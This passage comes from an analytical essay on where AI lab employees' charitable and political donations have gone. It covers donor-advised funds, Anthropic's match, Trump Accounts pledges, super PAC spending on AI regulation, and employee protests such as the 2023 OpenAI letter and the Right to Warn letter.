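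## Where have the first gifts gone?

Anthropic's employees have probably donated shares worth more than $1 billion at the IPO price, not counting the company's match. Outsiders can see little of where the money went, because most public information comes from Anthropic's accounts, which cover the company's spending but not which charities its employees chose.

### What has left employees' hands

Anthropic's accounts for 2025 reportedly include about $540 million of charitable contributions. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the expense as non-cash, so the company seems to have paid in stock. A company's expenses include its own gifts but not its employees', which suggests that most of this was the donation match. If all of it was, staff gave between $180 million (if every gift was matched 3-to-1) and $540 million (if every gift was matched 1-to-1). The total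 was probably near the bottom of that range, because people hired after May 2024 would have had little vested stock to give by 2025.

Anthropic's stock has risen a lot since then. Its shares sold for about $5.60 in the 2025 buyback and $25.91 in the 2026 tender offer. If the company valued its gifts between those prices, the same shares would be worth between $1.7 billion and $8 billion at the IPO price. A donor-advised fund (DAF) that kept them could now have far more to grant than the donor expected, while one that sold them quickly would have missed most of the rise.

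Staff gave again in August 2026, and the company matched their gifts with 28 million shares. If those donors had the same mix of early joiners and later hires as the people who have pledged, they gave about 12 million shares of their own, worth about $1 billion at the IPO price. With the match, charities or DAFs received about $3.3 billion of stock.

Employees also had cash to give after the 2025 buyback and the 2026 tender offer. But Anthropic matches only gifts of shares, so cash makes more sense for things the match doesn't cover, such as campaign donations, or for people who have already given as much as the company will match.

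Gifts from OpenAI's donation rounds are harder to trace because the company isn't reported to match them, so there is no matching expense from which to estimate how much employees gave.

### Why the recipients are mostly unknown

The charity that runs a DAF must file a public tax return every year listing the American organisations to which it granted more than $5,000 and how much each one got, but it doesn't have to say which account the money came from. If a provider with 10,000 accounts reports $3 million for a group that trains AI safety researchers, readers can't tell whether the money came from one Anthropic engineer or from 50 people with no connection to an AI lab.

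The recipient's tax return doesn't help much either, because public charities can generally black out donors' names in the copy they release. The recipient may not even know who the donor is, since DAF donors can usually give anonymously. A DAF provider that reports by calendar year can also wait until November 2027 to file its 2026 return, so even a list of grants without donors' names could be a year away.

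Private foundations have to publish each grant they make, which is how Fortune could report in November 2026 that most of the Musk Foundation's giving in 2025 went to another Musk non-profit. Anthropic's founders haven't decided how they will give away their 80%. If they use private foundations, anyone can look up the grants, but if they use donor-advised funds (DAFs), we may learn only what they choose to tell us.

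A donor can also use a DAF openly. Anthropic's $50 million for Bay Area non-profits goes through a DAF at the San Francisco Foundation, and Canelakes lists the recipients of the first $500,000: a food bank, the charity GLIDE, a winter shelter and the firefighters' toy programme. This was company money, but an employee could publish her grants the same way.

Many employees have a good reason to give anonymously. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press (in a story carried by KSL) that once people find out someone is about to become a billionaire, anyone who can get their email address or phone number will be "knocking down their door". Anonymity also makes it harder for a donor to buy influence, since a charity can't try to please someone it can't identify. But a donor can still tell the charity privately who she is without telling the public.

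### Gifts with a named recipient

Some of the best-documented gifts from leaders of AI companies are for Trump Accounts, a US government programme of investment accounts for children under 18 that has nothing to do with AI safety. The Treasury puts in $1,000 for each child born between 2025 and 2028, and others can add more.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that an Anthropic co-founder would donate to the Trump Accounts programme within weeks. CNA's *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids*, a Reuters report, identifies the donor as Tom Brown, citing one unnamed source. Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions* quotes Bessent calling it a "large gift" but gives no amount. As of 26 November, the gift was still only planned. The programme has been able to hold donated stock since September,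 but most of Brown's Anthropic shares are still locked up, so he will probably give cash or other stock unless the lock-up has an exception.

Elon Musk's promise is much larger. According to Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026), SpaceX, which owns xAI, will put one new share into every active Trump Account, and Musk will add one of his own. The company's shares are due in December and Musk's in June 2027, when his lock-up ends. There are almost 70 million accounts, so his pledge is worth about $8.9 billion at the closing price on the day of the announcement, or about 1% of his SpaceX stock. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband have also pledged about 2 million of their shares.

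| Donor | Date | Donor's own gift | Recipient | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | 2025 | Probably nearer $180 million than $540 million, at the prices of the time | DAFs or charities, not named | Unknown |
| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | About $1 billion at the IPO price | DAFs or charities, not named | Unknown |
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | Expected by the end of 2026 | Amount not given | Trump Accounts | Other |
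| Gwynne Shotwell and her husband, SpaceX | Pledged October 2026 | About $255 million | Trump Accounts | Other |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Due June 2027 | About $8.9 billion | Trump Accounts | Other |

Only the first two gifts in the table have been completed, and outsiders can't tell how they were divided among causes. They could have funded any mix of AI safety research, model evaluation, policy work, malaria nets and animal welfare.

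Some staff were probably giving before they had any stock to donate. Transformer names Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, among those who have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. If they have kept it, each has given away a tenth of their income since signing, but the pledge doesn't require them to say where the money went.

Neither the optimists nor the critics would have predicted gifts to Trump Accounts, a children's savings programme. A donor mainly worried about AI catastrophe would be unlikely to choose it, and it isn't the convenient safety research that critics expect lab staff to fund.

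The gifts could still help the donors' companies. Anthropic has clashed with the Trump administration over AI policy, and CNA calls Brown's donation the latest sign of the company's effort to improve relations. Brown has become one of Anthropic's main contacts with the government, and *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes him as a new donor to Republican causes. Musk's gift would give SpaceX tens of millions of young shareholders. Christopher Brankin of the brokerage Mitrade told Reuters that the gift builds a "massive, long-term retail shareholder base".

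But Brown may just like the idea of giving children a stake in the stock market, and one gift of unknown size is weak evidence of how he will use the rest of his Anthropic stock, worth about $20 billion. Gifts like these are also easier to find than most, because a donation meant to please an administration only works if the administration hears about it, while a grant to an interpretability lab does just as much good anonymously. So the gifts we can see probably make lab donors look more political than they are.

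### What grantmakers expect

The prospect of lab money has already changed what other funders do. KSL reports that in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". The cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly has secured investment this year to build a supply chain for the mobile phones that poor households need to receive its payments, betting that donations will grow enough to make the supply chain worthwhile.

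Some individual donors are giving sooner for the same reason. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio argued in December 2025 that money given before the Anthropic windfall would do more good than money given after it. Suppose a charity has $2 million this year and expects $20 million next year. A $200,000 donation adds 10% to its budget now but only 1% next year. The early money could also pay for the staff and systems the charity will need to spend the $20 million well. If the windfall never comes, though, charities that expanded for it could be in trouble.

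Advisers are competing for the new donors. Coefficient invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds for causes such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare. It told Transformer that in the past few years it had raised over $300 million for global health and wellbeing from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, but that total isn't limited to people from AI labs. Transformer expects lab staff to give through other groups that advise large donors on AI safety as well, including Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project. This is a forecast, and advisers that hope to attract lab donors have some reason to talk up the windfall.

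Animal charities are hopeful too. Before the listing, The Information reported that philanthropies were already talking to potential donors at AI companies, and that the industry's ties to effective altruism could bring money to causes most donors overlook, such as shrimp welfare. Shorb expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. He said his relationships with philanthropic advisers might matter more than his contact with a couple of Anthropic employees, which makes sense if many donors are too busy to choose charities themselves.

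If lab staff rely on advisers, a few people could direct a lot of the money. Coefficient raised this problem itself in an October 2025 post, saying it had "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asking other funders to correct its blind spots. Employees who hand their money to Coefficient won't correct those blind spots. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says there is plenty of room for other organisations and doesn't expect his to dominate.

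Relying on advisers would make the critics' main worry less likely to come true directly, because the employee who owns the stock would no longer choose the charity. But the worry would remain if the adviser, who depends on donors, wanted to keep those from the labs happy.

### Will lab donors avoid groups that want AI development halted?

Critics predict that lab staff will fund safety work that suits their employers and neglect groups that want to stop the labs. These groups include PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in building the most powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety non-profits, which now argues for a halt. According to Transformer, these two and a similar group called Evitable are unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic stock, and more is likely to go to non-profits that evaluate models, do alignment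 research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or develop pragmatic rules for the industry.

People already disagree about whether this has happened at a larger funder. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's main donors were early Anthropic investors, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, so the suspicion is understandable. But grantmakers reject most groups that want their money, and Coefficient could have turned PauseAI down because it thought the campaign wouldn't work.

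Giving records can't distinguish lab donors who simply share the same views from donors who are biased. If an engineer gives PauseAI nothing, her DAF statement won't show whether she believes that public campaigns for a pause make politicians take AI risk less seriously, or whether her Anthropic stock has kept her from seeing the strength of PauseAI's case.

Karnofsky has argued for measures that lower the risks without holding companies back, according to Transformer. Critics suspect his employer's interests have shaped this view, but it is also sensible for someone who thinks that a pause is politically impossible and that modest improvements could still prevent a disaster.

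Lab staff would probably give little to these groups even if their stock had no effect on them. People who think labs make AI more dangerous are less likely to work at one. The match also favors research over campaigning, because it covers little political work.

One large gift from an Anthropic shareholder to PauseAI or MIRI would disprove the claim that lab staff never fund their employer's opponents, but not the more plausible claim that they do so less than they otherwise would. A small share of the total going to such groups wouldn't prove the critics right either. Staff pledges and the match are worth about $66 billion, so even 0.1% would be $66 million, an enormous sum for groups of this size.

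Jaan Tallinn's giving shows that a large stake in an AI lab doesn't always stop someone from backing groups that want to slow AI development. He co-founded Skype and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He has also funded MIRI for many years and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he was rich and worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, so he may not be much of a guide to what a 30-year-old engineer will do with her first fortune.

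Transformer also predicts that lab staff won't fund organisations that push for less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. A donor who cared only about her share price might well support one of those. If Anthropic's staff give to neither side of the regulation debate, money can't fully explain their choices.

The best test would follow the same employees as they sell. Suppose that while they hold their stock, a group of safety-motivated staff give 1% of their AI grants to organisations that want a halt. If that rose to 5% after they moved their money into index funds but stayed in their jobs, it would be good evidence that the stock had influenced them. If it stayed at 1%, their beliefs or their colleagues would be a better explanation. Researchers should compare the sellers with colleagues who kept their stock, because news about AI could change everyone's giving. The lock-up ends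 in stages during 2027, so such a study will soon be possible, but it would need volunteers to share their DAF records.

### Which charities will take the money?

Some of the organisations that lab staff might want to fund won't accept their money. The table gives the policies that Transformer reported in March 2026.

| Organisation | Work | Position on lab money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
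| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Supports AI journalism and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and personal gifts from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI labs |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Research and, in some cases, advocacy | No published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from lab employees |

METR's written rule would let it accept a donation from an Anthropic engineer with no role in those decisions, but METR told Transformer that it has generally been much stricter in practice. So if METR turns out to have received little from lab staff, that will be weak evidence that they didn't want to fund it.

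Refusing gifts from lab employees protects a watchdog's independence but can leave it smaller than its competitors. If two evaluators do equally good work and only one accepts these gifts, the other may soon have fewer staff and less influence, even if donors would have preferred it. Funders with no ties to the labs could prevent this by giving more to the groups that refuse, which would be a good use of their money.

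Disclosure is a weaker safeguard, and it has to be prompt. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard maths problems, and Epoch drew criticism in early 2025 because many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. The funding gave people a reason to question the results, even though it didn't make the problems easier.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle the risks of more powerful models. The new version requires the outside bodies that review Anthropic's safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the sort of non-profits that might do these reviews.

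A non-profit that reviews AI models could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on their price. One with a $20 million budget, half of it from donor-advised funds full of Anthropic stock, would lose $5 million, a quarter of its budget, if the shares lost half their value and those donors cut their grants to match. Its managers would know this when they decided how harshly to write about a new model. They could reduce the problem by asking donors to sell the stock and commit several years of funding in cash.

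The commenter who predicted that lab donors would be reluctant to oppose the companies that pay them also warned that groups taking the donors' money could lose credibility, because critics could portray them as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar sees the same danger in paying people to hold you accountable, and he thinks the whole industry needs accountability mechanisms. But he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, since they know more about it than about global health.

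Pooled funds make any rule about lab money harder to apply. Tarbell refuses personal gifts from lab employees, but it has received money from Longview, and Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer. If employees give large amounts to those grantmakers, some of their money could reach Tarbell without anyone breaking its rule. Tarbell could ask grantmakers to pay it only from other donors' money, but this would make little difference if the grantmakers then covered more of their other grants with the employees' money.

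If an Anthropic executive gives anonymously through a donor-advised fund, METR can't turn the money down on that basis because it doesn't know whose money it is. It could refuse all anonymous grants, but then it would also turn away donors who have nothing to do with AI companies and just want privacy.

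## Which side have lab staff paid for in politics?

Political gifts are far easier to trace than grants from a donor-advised fund. Federal campaigns and political committees must report the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives them more than $200 in total, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the reports online. No employer matches these gifts, and donors can't deduct them from their taxes. A $7,000 gift to a candidate therefore costs an Anthropic engineer the full $7,000. For the same net cost, an early joiner who hasn't used up her match could send about $60,000 to charity. Staff can give to candidates who want to regulate their own employer.

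Four such candidates, all Democrats, ran for Congress in 2026. Alex Bores was the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener led the effort to pass California's SB 53. Both laws require AI companies to be more open about risk. Manny Rutinel helped design Colorado's AI law. Valerie Foushee, a sitting member of Congress from North Carolina, also supports AI safety rules.

### What the filings leave out

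An individual may give a federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. The same $7,000 limit applies to a billionaire co-founder and a junior engineer, so a candidate's total from a lab's staff mostly reflects how many of them gave.

Super PACs, by contrast, can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising, but they can't coordinate it with the candidate. They have to name their donors, but a donor can be a non-profit that keeps its own donors secret. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has three allied super PACs, is one such non-profit. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from others, some of whom may work at labs.

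Tax law encourages staff to use this less visible route. Someone who gives appreciated stock to an advocacy non-profit avoids the capital gains tax she would owe on selling it, according to a correction to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Gifts to a campaign don't get this benefit.

The public records also contain mistakes. Transformer found that one person who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 was still listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of later donations. Its tracker of FEC filings shows a Google researcher giving Bores $14,000, twice the legal maximum, so the campaign presumably counted some of it twice or had to return it. The tracker also covers only selected AI-related committees and candidates, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. It doesn't list Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown's Republican donations, which Shultz reported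 in October.

Federal filings also leave out state elections. Anthropic employees gave over $64,000 to Massachusetts campaigns while legislators there were considering AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). A dozen of them gave about $470,000 to Xavier Becerra in the last weeks of California's primary for governor, or about $39,000 each, roughly the most state law allows (Paviour, *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra*). It is hard to know what these donors wanted, because a governor can sign or veto AI bills but also influences taxes, which matter to people about to sell millions of dollars of stock.

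### Counting Anthropic's donors

By early March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of Bores, Foushee, Wiener and Rutinel, according to Transformer. One person could give the four campaigns at most $28,000 in total, so the money came from at least 15 people.

By 17 October the total on Transformer's tracker had risen to $674,562, which does not include gifts from the last weeks before the election. The table compares the smallest number of donors who could have given each sum with the number of people named on the tracker.

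| Candidate | Given by Anthropic staff | Fewest possible donors | Donors named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $263,000 | 38 | 47 | Lost his primary in June |
| Scott Wiener | $202,199 | 29 | 39 | Elected to the House |
| Manny Rutinel | $191,863 | 28 | 40 | Elected to the House |
| Valerie Foushee | $17,500 | 3 | 3 | Won her primary in March |

Many people gave to more than one candidate, so the four lists contain only 65 different names, or 1.2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Donors make up a somewhat larger share of the employees who could legally give, because US law bars foreigners without permanent residence from donating.

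Those who gave tended to give a lot. Thirty of Bores's 47 donors gave the legal maximum of $7,000, though half of that was for a general election he didn't reach, and his campaign would have needed their permission to keep it. Transformer found that Anthropic employees had given over $880,000 to all federal campaigns by the end of March, an average of more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. The biggest donor had given more than $146,000, which must have gone to at least 21 candidates given the legal maximum.

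Some of the donors had already said in public that they feared AI. Evan Hubinger gave the maximum to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel, and Joe Carlsmith gave it to Rutinel. Drake Thomas, who has wondered whether his charitable pledge was a mistake because it ruled out political use, gave $17,500 to three of the four. But $7,000 is less than 0.02% of the average Anthropic employee's stake, so a gift of that size is better evidence of which side a donor supports than of how much she would sacrifice for it.

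Party loyalty can't explain the gifts to Bores, even though technology workers around San Francisco mostly vote for Democrats. He was running across the country in a Democratic primary, in one of the most Democratic districts in the US, so a donor who just wanted a Democrat to win had no reason to help him. Staff at Meta gave more like ordinary Democrats. Transformer's tracker lists 107 contributions from them, averaging $290, to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, and only 12 to Bores. Anthropic staff made 11 contributions to El-Sayed and 80 to Bores.

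### Larger gifts

Anthropic employees have also given about $4.15 million to super PACs that support AI safeguards, six times what they gave the four campaigns. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, the main super PAC allied with Public First Action, and five of his employees gave a combined total of more than $2 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. The researcher Daniel Ziegler gave $790,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores.

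These gifts are better evidence of conviction, because a million dollars is a lot of money even to most people who own Anthropic stock. But they come from very few people. Six people, including Amodei, Lofgren and Ziegler, gave over three-quarters of the money from Anthropic staff on the tracker.

Amodei gave on 4 May and the other five gave between 8 and 22 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The five may have been following their chief executive's example, or responding to the millions a rival group was spending against Bores just before his primary.

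One of the six, Jan Leike, also gave $100,000 to each of Public First's two sister super PACs, one supporting Democrats and the other Republicans. He left OpenAI for Anthropic after complaining that it cared more about "shiny products" than safety, so he was worried about AI before he worked for Amodei.

### What the companies gave

Anthropic's own political donations reflect the company's position, not necessarily its staff's. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the money is for public education and policy work and that the group may not use it to influence any election. The company says it gave the money because AI is advancing too fast for transparency rules alone to be enough, and it wants governments to have the power to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

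For two months the press reported that the first gift would pay for election advertising, and neither the company nor the group corrected this. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic did not disclose that the money was restricted to education until a reporter asked about the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic may therefore have restricted the gift more because of the law than because it was reluctant to get involved. The restriction also matters less than it seems to, because lawyers usually take the tax rules to mean that a group like this must keep its election spending below half of its total. Each dollar that Anthropic restricts to education therefore leaves room for the group to spend another donor's dollar on elections.

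Corporations can't give to federal candidates, but they can run a political action committee (PAC) that their employees fund. In April, Anthropic set up one called AnthroPAC. Employees may give it up to $5,000 a year, and it was meant to support both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). By mid-October, more than 100 employees had given it $360,074.

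State rules are looser than federal ones. Just before the November election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to a New York Post report cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). Meta runs a federal PAC and four organisations that support state candidates. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all given to both parties' attorney-general groups, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*.

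### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

The biggest political gifts about AI from anyone at a frontier lab went to the other side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants a light national framework for AI and opposes candidates such as Bores. They each gave another $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, bringing their total to $50 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Distances Itself From Cofounder’s Political Donations*.

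Brockman explained the gifts in a post on X in December 2025. Business Insider (2026) quotes him saying that the government should work closely with people who build AI to "ensure AI is developed responsibly at home and that we remain globally competitive". Someone could make these gifts because they sincerely believe that a patchwork of state laws would give China the lead, or because they want to protect a large stake in OpenAI.

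OpenAI says the gifts were personal, it has given nothing to super PACs, and it has no employee PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that giving in a "personal capacity" lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections while its president is one of the biggest spenders in them.

Most of Leading the Future's money comes from investors, though. It raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of its spending is also hard to trace. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

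The two sides fought hardest over Bores, who lost. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 Leading the Future supported, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Brockman had pulled out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

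xAI's Elon Musk spent far more than anyone at the other labs, over $445 million. About half of it went to supporting Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. His gifts are poor evidence about AI rules, because he has many other political and business interests.

### Staff at the other labs

The best comparison between labs comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reviewed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table uses its figures for OpenAI and the one large DeepMind gift. The other figures come from Transformer's tracker, whose Google page covers the whole company up to June.

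| Staff of | Filings up to | To the four campaigns | To groups supporting AI safeguards | To Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | $674,562 | $4.15 million | None listed |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | $179,000, to Bores and Wiener | $405,000, from three people | $25 million, from Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Google, including DeepMind | June 2026 | $195,701 | $250,000, from one DeepMind engineer | None listed |
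| Meta | November 2026 | $63,702 | $100,000, from one person | None listed |
| xAI | No figures | No figures | No figures | No figures |

Meta's figures are probably too high, because two of the donors also appear in Anthropic's list. One gave the $100,000, and the other, a former intern, gave $14,000 to the campaigns. Without those two, Meta's staff gave the four campaigns under $50,000 and the super PACs nothing.

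The overwhelming majority of lab staff who donated gave to the side that wants more regulation. But most of the money went to the other side, because the Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, about four times what all the other donors in the table gave combined.

### Selection or loyalty?

Anthropic's staff and its chief executive supported the same candidates. This could be because the company attracts people who worry about AI, or because its employees adopt the company's politics. We can't tell which from Anthropic's filings alone.

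Donations from OpenAI employees are some evidence that lab staff don't give simply out of loyalty to their employer. Sixteen gave Bores a total of $86,000 while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for the campaign against him. Seventeen gave to Wiener, though OpenAI's leaders had publicly opposed his earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. In June, Transformer's tracker listed Brockman as the only OpenAI donor to Leading the Future. Many of the largest OpenAI donors seem to work on AI safety, which suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic employ the same type of donor. Anthropic appears to have more of them, since 45 of its employees had given to Bores by June, almost three times as many as at OpenAI.

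Staff at 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving and the safety research group Redwood Research also gave money to Bores and Wiener. Because these donors don't work at a lab, shared beliefs, or at least a shared social circle, explain their gifts better than loyalty to an employer does.

Loyalty probably matters more for AnthroPAC. Its donors include account executives and accountants, while none of the 65 people who gave to the four campaigns held those jobs. Benzinga's *Anthropic Spreads Its Bets Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's campaign donations went almost equally to Republicans and Democrats, as we would expect from a company that needs support from both parties. The researchers and engineers who chose their own candidates gave to Democrats who had written or supported AI rules.

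An employer's politics could also affect how many people give, even if it doesn't change what they believe. An Anthropic employee who gave to Bores was on the same side as her chief executive, while an OpenAI employee who did so was publicly listed among people opposing her company's president. Some of her OpenAI colleagues may have agreed with her but not donated. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors have talent that is "hard to replace" and presumably feel secure in their jobs. Colleagues who feel less secure might be more reluctant to give.

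A rule that applies to every lab can still help Anthropic if it burdens rivals more. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect the policies Public First supports would do this. Jack Schlossberg, one of Bores's opponents, told him he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Fortune (2026).

That suspicion is hard to rule out for Anthropic's staff, because they have not yet funded anything on this list that their employer is known to oppose. It makes little sense for the OpenAI employees, who own stock in the company supposedly being harmed. Their donations are the best evidence in the filings that people will fund rules that could cost their own company money. It is less clear how much those rules could cost, since Bores and Wiener are best known for transparency laws, which are much cheaper for a lab than a limit on training.

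## What have staff done when safety and the share price pulled apart?

OpenAI employees who gave to Alex Bores risked little more than $7,000 and some awkwardness with their company's president. Since 2023, lab staff have also signed open letters, refused contracts and resigned, and a few of them risked far more. These acts are a useful check on what motivates lab donors, because no match or tax deduction reduced what staff stood to lose. But we can infer motives from an act only if an employee worried about safety would have behaved differently from one who cared only about money.

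### The letter to bring back Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of its 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director who had helped remove Altman, also signed.

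Many of them stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Thrive was still preparing to buy but assumed Altman would return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

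Altman got his job back late on Tuesday, and the sale was on again. Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, and possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. An equal split of $1 billion among 770 employees would be about $1.3 million each, but the real split was surely uneven, and some of the stock belonged to outside investors.

Many of the OpenAI employees who signed the letter threatening to resign didn't expect to have to do so. Staff had little wish to work at Microsoft, partly because they would have lost the chance to sell their stock, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which relays a Business Insider report. The technology site Wccftech, citing the same report, adds that a former employee called the threat a bluff and that others had felt pressure to sign. Shontell understood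 that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter. Once 500 colleagues had signed, another signature made little difference, but anyone who hadn't signed might be noticed if Altman came back.

None of this shows that OpenAI's staff chose money over safety. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it, and it never publicly accused him of neglecting safety. Matsakis and Albergotti reported in *OpenAI staff uneasy after Sam Altman’s return* that the board still hadn't explained further a week after he came back, which left some employees uneasy. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported that the signers accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". An employee could have signed because she believed in the mission and thought the board was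 wrecking the company, or just because she wanted to sell her shares.

We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 747 signatures about why people signed. They are better evidence that a board should expect nearly the whole staff, including the people hired to work on safety, to oppose it if it removes a popular chief executive just before a share sale and doesn't explain why.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

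Employees normally keep their vested stock whatever they say about the company after leaving. But in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the promise existed. Those who refused to make the promise, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was "likely worth millions of dollars", according to a passage from Piper's report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

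Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On LessWrong, where the user simeon_c had suggested that funders reward him for this, Kokotajlo said he thought the equity he had passed up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed that this meant the family had $15 left for every $85 he gave up. TIME puts the stock at about $2 million, which would have left them with roughly $350,000.

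He said he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. By June he was telling the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing to be the first there", a remark quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

Kokotajlo may have lost nothing in the end. After Vox's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The company then told former employees that their stock was safe whether or not they had signed. But Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity when he made his choice, and that expectation is the relevant evidence of his motives.

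Refusing to sign seems a poor trade for someone who cared mainly about money, even though it protected his career prospects in AI safety. One commenter on the LessWrong thread argued that anyone who signs such an agreement should be ruled out of leading an AI safety organisation. But few jobs in the field would have made up for $2 million, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

No earlier refusal was publicly known when Vox broke the story. The others who left were not necessarily putting money first. Most people who leave a company don't plan to denounce it, so they lost nothing by promising not to. Some had as little as a week to decide. A safety-motivated employee might also have signed because she thought $2 million for charity would do more good than her freedom to speak, a question another commenter raised about Kokotajlo's choice. Outsiders could not tell her apart from a colleague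 who wanted the money for herself.

Piper reported that OpenAI could also shut former staff out of future tender offers, which may be the only practical chance to sell a private company's stock. That threat remains even if a company promises not to cancel anyone's shares. A stock market listing largely removes it, because former employees can sell to anyone once the lock-up ends. Former Anthropic staff who want to criticize the company should therefore find it easier to do so in 2027 than former OpenAI staff did in 2024.

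### Open letters that employers hadn't asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter called "Right to Warn". They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while governments don't, and that confidentiality agreements stop them from doing it. According to The Hill, they asked the companies to give up any agreement that bans criticism about risk, support a culture of open criticism, and provide a way to raise concerns anonymously.

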